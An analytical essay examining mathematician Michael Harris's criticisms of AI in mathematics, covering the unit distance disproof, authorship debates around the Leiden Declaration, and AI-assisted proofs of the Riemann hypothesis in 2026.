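Harris put the argument about Go into symbols. Its first line is that people said an AI could never solve the game. The conclusion doesn't depend on this line, which only reports what some people believed and serves to make today's doubters look like yesterday's. The second line, that AlphaZero solved Go, is true in a loose sense. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays Go better than any human, but nobody has solved the full-size game in the strict sense of knowing who wins under perfect play. The third, that Go is a game, is uncontroversial. Harris calls the fourth, that mathematics is also a game, dubious, but traces it to the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne, who said he chose his career when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Deligne meant that he enjoyed the work, whereas Go is a game in the sense that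 it has rules and a winner.

Even if all four lines were true, they would not yield the conclusion that AI will "solve" mathematics, as Harris's symbols showed. Write $S(\alpha,x)$ for "program $\alpha$ solves $x$" and $\Gamma$ for the set of games. To get from Go to mathematics, the argument needs another premise:

$$\forall x,y\in\Gamma\;\bigl(\exists\alpha\,S(\alpha,x)\rightarrow\exists\beta\,S(\beta,y)\bigr)$$

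The unstated premise is that if some program solves one game, then for every other game there is a program that solves it. Nobody has a reason to believe this.

But people who bring up Go are usually making a forecast, which does not have to be a valid deduction. They can put the argument better than Harris does. AlphaZero improved by playing games whose winner could be determined automatically. Proofs can also be checked automatically, so similar practice may make programs good at proving theorems. This shared feature plausibly explains the success at Go. It also suggests that progress should be slower in parts of mathematics that no program can score, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

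Harris published his objection in June 2026, a few months before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. The forecasters were right about proving theorems. Harris's point about logic still stands because it didn't depend on the outcome, but a reader who doubted the forecast because of it would have been badly misled.

The analogy with AlphaZero is inexact. AlphaZero specialized in board games, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the unit distance counterexample came from a general model that the company had not tuned for mathematics. Both kinds of system learn through practice and reward, but the newer ones started from human writing, which AlphaZero never used.

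### Progressive defeatism

In the summer of 2025, Harris attended the American Mathematical Society's once-a-decade algebraic geometry meeting in Fort Collins, Colorado. He found that quite a few colleagues there had worked with AI companies, and some had helped design benchmarks for them. Such work was no longer unusual. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) describes several recent gatherings of mathematicians and developers, including Epoch's FrontierMath symposium.

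Harris asked his colleagues what they thought they were doing. One wanted to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared the arrival of AI in mathematics to a bulldozer and thought it better to climb on top than to stand in its path. In Silicon Reckoner, Harris calls this attitude progressive defeatism. People cooperate with a development they dislike because they think nothing can stop it, and they hope to save some of their values by cooperating. He heard the same reasoning when Columbia, his own university, defended the agreement it had just signed with the federal government.

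The colleague with the bulldozer made a good forecast, since a few professors refusing to write test questions would hardly have stopped companies with that much money. But three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tsingos reports, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter condemning AI companies for using unsolved problems to test their latest models. The need for such a letter suggests that years of cooperation have not given mathematicians much influence over how companies use their problems.

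Some contributors may not be defeatists. Harris allows that his colleagues could have hidden real enthusiasm from him to avoid a harangue. Surge AI, which sells expert training data, asked the mathematicians behind its Riemann-bench why they did the work. It reports that they believed better AI was the only way they would see the deepest conjectures of their fields resolved in their lifetimes. Surge AI has an obvious interest in publishing that answer, but it is believable, and the Riemann hypothesis has since been proved.

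By July 2026 Harris was considering a kind of defeatism himself, though with heavy irony. He wrote on Silicon Reckoner that he was looking for ways to make peace with his profession's dependence on people who, by conventional moral standards, belong in prison. He recalled eating pizza in the 1980s without any pangs of conscience, when organized crime controlled much of the business. He added that mathematics had been a refuge from that sort of cynicism but perhaps would not always be one, "and maybe that will be all right". The problem he describes is real. The post also quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who told a colleague that any PhD student not paying $200 a month for the best models was crazy. If Buzzard is right, a student who follows Harris's principles will fall behind those who don't.

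Harris says that alternatives to defeatism are easy to find, and First Proof is a good example. Its organizers decided for themselves what a fair test would be and used it to test the companies' public products, rather than boycotting the models or writing questions on request.

### Why companies want theorems

Harris says AI companies regard mathematics as the purest form of reasoning and therefore as a necessary step toward artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work. He says they want to make money from that system, and he quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told investors in March 2026 that people would one day buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

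Harris's test case is the Riemann hypothesis. He is unconvinced by the claim that a proof would matter for encryption, which relies on prime numbers, because computers have already checked the hypothesis far enough that the evidence is as good as a proof for any commercial purpose. He concludes that companies want the theorem as a trophy. The million-dollar prize for a proof is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025, but the fame attracts far larger sums from investors.

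Tony, the commenter who had offered to referee papers with AI, disputes this on Silicon Reckoner. He writes about Google's staff as "we", admits that they were at first overexcited by their results, and says that they have since shown restraint. He says that in his experience OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build general capabilities, and that they have a right to announce it if they solve important problems along the way. Another commenter calls mathematics a "research playground", and says that researchers developed methods to raise scores on competition mathematics, which then made the models better at writing code, which customers pay for. The commenter warns that this is partly gossip, but adds that the labs' spending on mathematics was never large and may be tapering off.

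Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the Leiden Declaration, says companies care about mathematics because training on it improves a model's general reasoning. He says this in an interview that Harris translates in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. The companies' defenders say much the same, so Harris's allies and critics largely agree on the facts. They disagree about whether it matters that the companies are not pursuing mathematics for its own sake.

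Harris thinks outsiders should look at what executives tell investors rather than at what mathematicians inside the labs feel. His example is a television interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the ten August results and asked viewers to think about "that level of capability applied to biology". Harris adds that once OpenAI sells shares to the public, the law will require it to put shareholder returns above everything else. This overstates the law, because OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors will still press for returns.

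Tony asked what was wrong with Brockman's remark. Nothing was wrong with it as a report of what OpenAI had done, and the theorems are true whatever the company hoped to gain from them. The weak part is the move from mathematics to biology, which has the same gap as the argument about Go. A model can practice on mathematics because a program can check a proof within minutes, but a claim about a new drug may need years of experiments. Success in mathematics is some evidence that models will succeed in biology, but much weaker evidence than an investor might gather from the interview.

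Harris treats larger forecasts as stories the industry tells about itself. After the talks in Fort Collins, where he reported seeing no robots, he made fun of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for describing a consensus in San Francisco that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. In June 2026 he imagined Altman reading children a version of *Goldilocks* in which Papa Bear's hard bed stands for strict regulation, which lets China win the race, and Mama Bear's soft bed stands for lax regulation, which leads to human extinction.

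The jokes give a reason to distrust the speakers, who gain if people think their products are that powerful, but they are not evidence that the forecasts are false. Researchers with no AI products to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, also warn of extinction, and the joke about Fort Collins looked much weaker by the autumn of 2026. Harris makes a stronger point when he asks anyone who predicts a superintelligent mathematics machine where it will be built, who will build, power and operate it, and why. He applied these questions to Litt, who had given a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at an OpenAI meeting in August, and concluded that readers could safely ignore any scenario that left them unanswered. But Litt had said that his scenario was not a prediction. He was asking how mathematical progress might stall even if machines became better than people at mathematics, and readers can learn from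 that without answers to Harris's questions.

Harris also criticizes his own profession. He suspects that companies use mathematicians' praise to vouch for their products to investors. When a reader objected that mathematicians had not vouched for these products, Harris explained on Silicon Reckoner that he meant press releases and favorable news stories quoting distinguished mathematicians. The reader replied that mathematicians say AI is surprisingly good at solving problems, while companies would like customers to hear that mathematicians endorse the accuracy and reliability of AI models. Harris accepted this distinction as exactly his point.

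Praise from mathematicians is easy to find. Noga Alon of Princeton, for example, called the unit distance counterexample a "spectacular solution". Evidence that such praise influences investors is harder to find, and Harris himself began the charge with "if it's true". In the interview he cites, Brockman relied on the theorems and their cost, and quoted no mathematician. Reporters also sometimes include criticism. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes result and found them split, with some complaining that AI proofs can lack citations and thorough explanations.

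A Lean proof doesn't show investors whether a theorem is important, so a company still has to quote a mathematician on that. The mathematician Shane Kelly disclosed that he had used an AI model in preparing a preprint. To avoid advertising it, he left the model's name and its maker's name out of the paper and offered to supply them on request.

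## What counts as a mathematical contribution

### Reasons that people can share

Harris gives his own standard for a mathematical result in "Knowledge Collapse", where he holds that mathematicians seek understanding. He quotes the Fields Medalist William Thurston, who wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Harris found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from his department in 2026, though people also write what they think a funding agency wants to read.

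Harris uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the primes are, in a certain sense, scattered as randomly as possible. If they were not, there would be a pattern, and mathematicians would want to know why. Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In Boston Review, Harris calls such reasons the "tokens" of mathematical understanding, which are unrelated to the tokens that a language model predicts. A token can be a proof, a diagram or a new definition, but it counts as mathematics only if people can share it freely. He therefore describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which there are no trade secrets and nobody can sell understanding.

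In saying this, Harris breaks the rule he set himself in 2021, never to declare that something "is not mathematics". His claim also fits poorly with the case of Clifford Cocks, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In 1973 Cocks found essentially the encryption method that three researchers at MIT published a few years later as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, so other mathematicians could not use it. But it would be odd to say that he had not been doing mathematics, because he had a correct result and knew why it worked.

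Harris wants a mathematical result to be true, to show people why it is true, and to have a place in a community that teaches it and builds on it. A result can meet the first condition without the second, or the first two without the third, so a company that releases a correct proof has met only part of his standard.

Harris admits that philosophers disagree about what understanding is. One proposal is that it consists of the abilities that let someone reason successfully, and a program that settles open problems arguably has those abilities. Harris prefers the view that understanding requires a shared culture, which would exclude the programs, at least for now. His main evidence is that the First Proof team had trouble communicating with the systems it tested. This suggests that the programs were hard to work with in February 2026, but it does not show which definition is right.

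### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives nearly $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, because $25=5^2+0^2=3^2+4^2$ and one can swap the coordinates or change their signs. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and there are nearly $6n$ pairs. Some numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways than 25, and with the best choice the number of pairs grows at least as fast as

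$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c>0$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement, so that no fixed exponent above 1 is possible.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of its argument. One can think of Erdős's grid points as complex numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$, and of a step from one point to another at distance 1 as a number of absolute value 1. The model used larger number systems, called number fields, which contain the roots of more complicated polynomials, and let their degree grow without limit. If $f$ is half the degree, the construction gives a set $P$ of points with $\nu(P)$ unit distances, and there are fixed numbers $A>B>1$ for which

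$$2\nu(P)\ge A^{f}\quad\text{and}\quad |P|\le B^{f},\quad\text{so}\quad 2\nu(P)\ge |P|^{\log A/\log B}.$$

The exponent $\log A/\log B$ is greater than 1 and stays the same as $f$ grows, which Erdős thought impossible. In the mathematicians' version it is about $1+6\times10^{-38}$. Any fixed excess over 1, however small, refutes the conjecture.

Most of the ingredients came from people. A counting argument in the style of Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh supplies enough steps of length 1. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number fields that stay manageable as the degree grows, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had found ways to control how primes behave in them. Mathematicians had already used such towers to construct codes and sphere packings. The model's new step was to let the degree go to infinity in a problem about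 points in the plane, where most experts probably thought Erdős was right.

By Harris's standard this is a good result. The proof takes less than five pages, and specialists can explain why it works. They have also improved it. After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin saw that one prime number could replace the many the model had used, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" at that point.

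Harris was less impressed. In Boston Review he called the problem arguably less interesting in itself than a theorem another AI system had proved in March, and he attributed the excitement to OpenAI's publicity and to Erdős's name, which worked like a brand. He may well be right about the newspapers' excitement, but Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. In comments on Woit's blog post *End of Civilization News* (2026), Gil Kalai wrote that the problem is central to that field, and Nick Patterson expected the solution to lead to further advances.

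Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner that, if asked about the announcement, he would defer to the policy analyst Amanda Ianthe Greene, who asks who owns AI, who controls it and who profits, since its makers built it from everyone's writing. He criticized nine mathematicians for their silence on politics and found only a few partial exceptions among them. Gowers mentioned the environmental cost in parentheses. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Victor Wang came closest, by asking whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI to turn their papers into headline results with money at stake.

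The criticism is a little harsh on people who had agreed to explain some number theory, but Wang's question shows how the gift economy is relevant here. Three mathematicians gave their papers away, and OpenAI's model seems to have used them. OpenAI then gave away a proof, which anyone can read and improve, but kept the model. Harris's claim that nobody can sell mathematical understanding still holds for the proof, although OpenAI is selling access to programs that can find more proofs.

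### Aletheia and claims of autonomy

The March theorem that Harris preferred is in algebraic geometry and came from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. DeepMind presented the proof as completely autonomous, but Harris doubts that it was. Commercial secrecy and nondisclosure agreements hide the details of Aletheia's training. He writes that outsiders know only that the article introducing the system had twenty-eight coauthors, only a quarter of them mathematicians. He asks how much of the system's apparent autonomy depended on experts whose labor the company had bought.

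"Autonomous" can mean that nobody helped the program while it worked on the problem, or that no mathematician's expertise went into the program at all. Harris's doubt is mainly about training, so it concerns the second sense, but no mathematician is autonomous in that sense either, since they all had teachers. The number of coauthors is also weak evidence about autonomy, because building such a system takes many engineers.

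Secrecy makes it harder to give credit for a theorem, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Colleagues can ask a young mathematician where a clever trick came from and cite the right person, but if Aletheia uses one, they cannot tell whether it originated with the program or with a contractor who signed a nondisclosure agreement. For the unit distance proof, the nine commentators could at least quote some of the model's working, and they traced its ideas to particular papers.

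### Who can be an author

Harris helped write the Leiden Declaration, which includes a rule about credit. He recounts that it grew out of a week-long conference at Leiden University in September 2025, after which sixteen of the sixty participants spent eight months drafting it. Some of the drafters avoid AI completely, and others work with industry labs. By the end of July 2026, more than 3,300 people had signed the declaration and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

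The Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to humans in the mathematical community, not to automated systems, and that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Gowers objects that if an AI could read the literature, find problems, solve many of them and write formal proofs of its solutions, nothing would remain for a human to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales gave Harris the same reason for not endorsing the Declaration. Both men consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. Gowers had not signed by 31 July either, although he called the Declaration an important and positive contribution.

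Harris replied in Silicon Reckoner that reasoning will not settle who is an author, because authorship is a social convention. He cites the philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated the author as a fairly recent invention, and the historian Peter Galison, who studied large physics experiments. In 1988, years before one Stanford detector measured anything, its team decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers. A Fermilab collaboration later required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris calls such rules political decisions and thinks mathematicians will settle the status of AI the same way.

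Harris thinks an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the pile would not be the author. He asks whether Gowers's imagined AI would have intentions and, if so, why it would want to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer.

The blocks are a poor model of a program that searches for a proof, because they would fall the same way whatever the question was, and nothing checks what they spell out for mistakes. The OpenAI model had a target, and its working includes a reason for trying number fields: the huge degree of certain algebraic arrangements might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Claude's search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, which ended in a smaller result, was even less like an accident. According to Anthropic, one instance of Claude coordinated the work for 54 hours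 by sending written briefs to others. Each brief set a target, usually included a forecast of the outcome, and required a control case in which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that also works for the control case must contain a mistake.

Harris could answer that he asked for the intention to be an author, which requires more than searching for a proof. A chess program works toward checkmate without wanting to be world champion. But Anthropic also reports that Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. A person who did that would show the intention Harris has in mind. A model trained on human writing might make the offer only because people do so at that stage, and nobody knows how to tell whether it has the intention or is following the pattern. Harris's test is therefore hardest to apply to the systems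 people are arguing about.

On responsibility, Harris recalls the gas leak at Bhopal. Courts spent decades on claims about who was to blame, and nobody suggested that the leaking tank was at fault. But the claims were largely against Union Carbide, a corporation rather than a human being. Legislators made corporations liable because that was useful, and mathematicians could likewise hold AI responsible if they saw a purpose in it. This supports Harris's view that such matters are political, but it also means they could one day be decided against him. At present it is hard to see the purpose, since a model has no money or career to lose.

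In the situation Gowers imagines, Harris's intention test might leave a theorem with no author. The Declaration would still credit all the humans whose labor lies behind the result. Those people deserve citations, but a journal can hardly list them all as authors. OpenAI has said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how people and the system contributed. A plain statement of who did what would help readers under either rule, and the Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner signing as Grigori supports honesty but fears that hiring committees will hold such disclosures against people.

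### The Riemann hypothesis

In June 2026 Harris wrote that when mathematicians imagine AI making them obsolete, the point of no return is often an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He added that many of them describe this as a nightmare in which a million-line proof marks the defeat of human understanding. People who worry about dangerous AI had focused on the same problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign and says that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

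The proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November was seventeen times as long as the one in the nightmare. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, so its correctness is not in doubt.

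McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge at first said his unreleased written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge also bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

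He seems to have been right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors.

Mathematicians already know the general route of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated guide from a reading project by Bartosz Naskręcki, Harris's coauthor on the Leiden Declaration. The hypothesis says, in effect, that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from its predicted value by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. A zero of the Riemann zeta function in the wrong place would force larger deviations. The proof shows that, for arbitrarily large values of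 $Y$, certain combinations of weighted sums over primes never rise more than slightly above the size of $\sqrt{x}$ for any $x$ between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$. This limits the deviations in only one direction, but that is enough to exclude zeros to the right of the critical line. The zeta function's symmetry across that line then excludes them to the left as well.

The hard part is bounding the sums. The argument uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another, and results about the Galois representations attached to such forms. This is close to Harris's research, so he is unusually well placed to judge what mathematicians can learn from the proof.

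Knowing how a proof should proceed is still far from having a proof that a person can read. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but it does not prove any of the thirteen outright. Rubinstein describes it as a work in progress.

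Many people want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about it. In a summer lecture quoted by McBurnett, Terence Tao had argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting it, until it has its "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians are now doing this for the Riemann hypothesis, with much help from the same kind of program that found the proof.

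Harris is not known to have responded to the proof. By his standard it is so far an incomplete contribution, because it is certainly true but only a sketch of the reasons is in a form that people can share. The proof is the kind he described in his nightmare, but it is too early to call it a defeat for human understanding, and the first two weeks suggest otherwise. Alpöge also gave the proof away, as the gift economy requires, although Claude, like OpenAI's model, remains a commercial product.

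### Would an unsolved problem be better?

Grigori, the commenter who worried about disclosure, also made a more basic objection. If the community of mathematicians is what matters, he wrote, then it would have been better if Grigori Perelman had never proved the Poincaré conjecture and a large community had kept working on it for decades. He thought people who hold this view should admit it to themselves and to the agencies that fund them.

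Harris replied that the people trying to protect the profession would not recognize this as their aim. He called it "brutally reductive" to say that the community exists to solve problems, and asked what, or whom, it was supposed to solve them for. Grigori answered that he had always solved problems for himself, to understand something he had not understood before. This is close to Harris's own account of mathematics, except that Harris's account also involves other people. Harris allowed that some mathematicians may be genuine solipsists but did not believe most were.

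Perelman's case supports Harris's view better than his critic's. Perelman posted his work publicly online and later turned down the million-dollar prize. Other mathematicians spent several years writing out the details and teaching them to one another. The solution gave the community work to do, so people who value the community can welcome it.

Grigori added that outsiders will want a mathematical reason for preserving the community, not just a social one. Peter Scholze offered one when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration, in a statement that Woit reproduces. He wrote that mathematical ideas are like children and must grow over years, and that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. This is a good reason to pay people to study proofs and develop the ideas in them, including proofs found by machines. It is a weaker reason to refuse to work with AI companies, as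 Tasmin Chu proposes, if refusing delays a proof that those people would like to read. In his reply to Grigori, Harris does not say how long a delay would be worth accepting.
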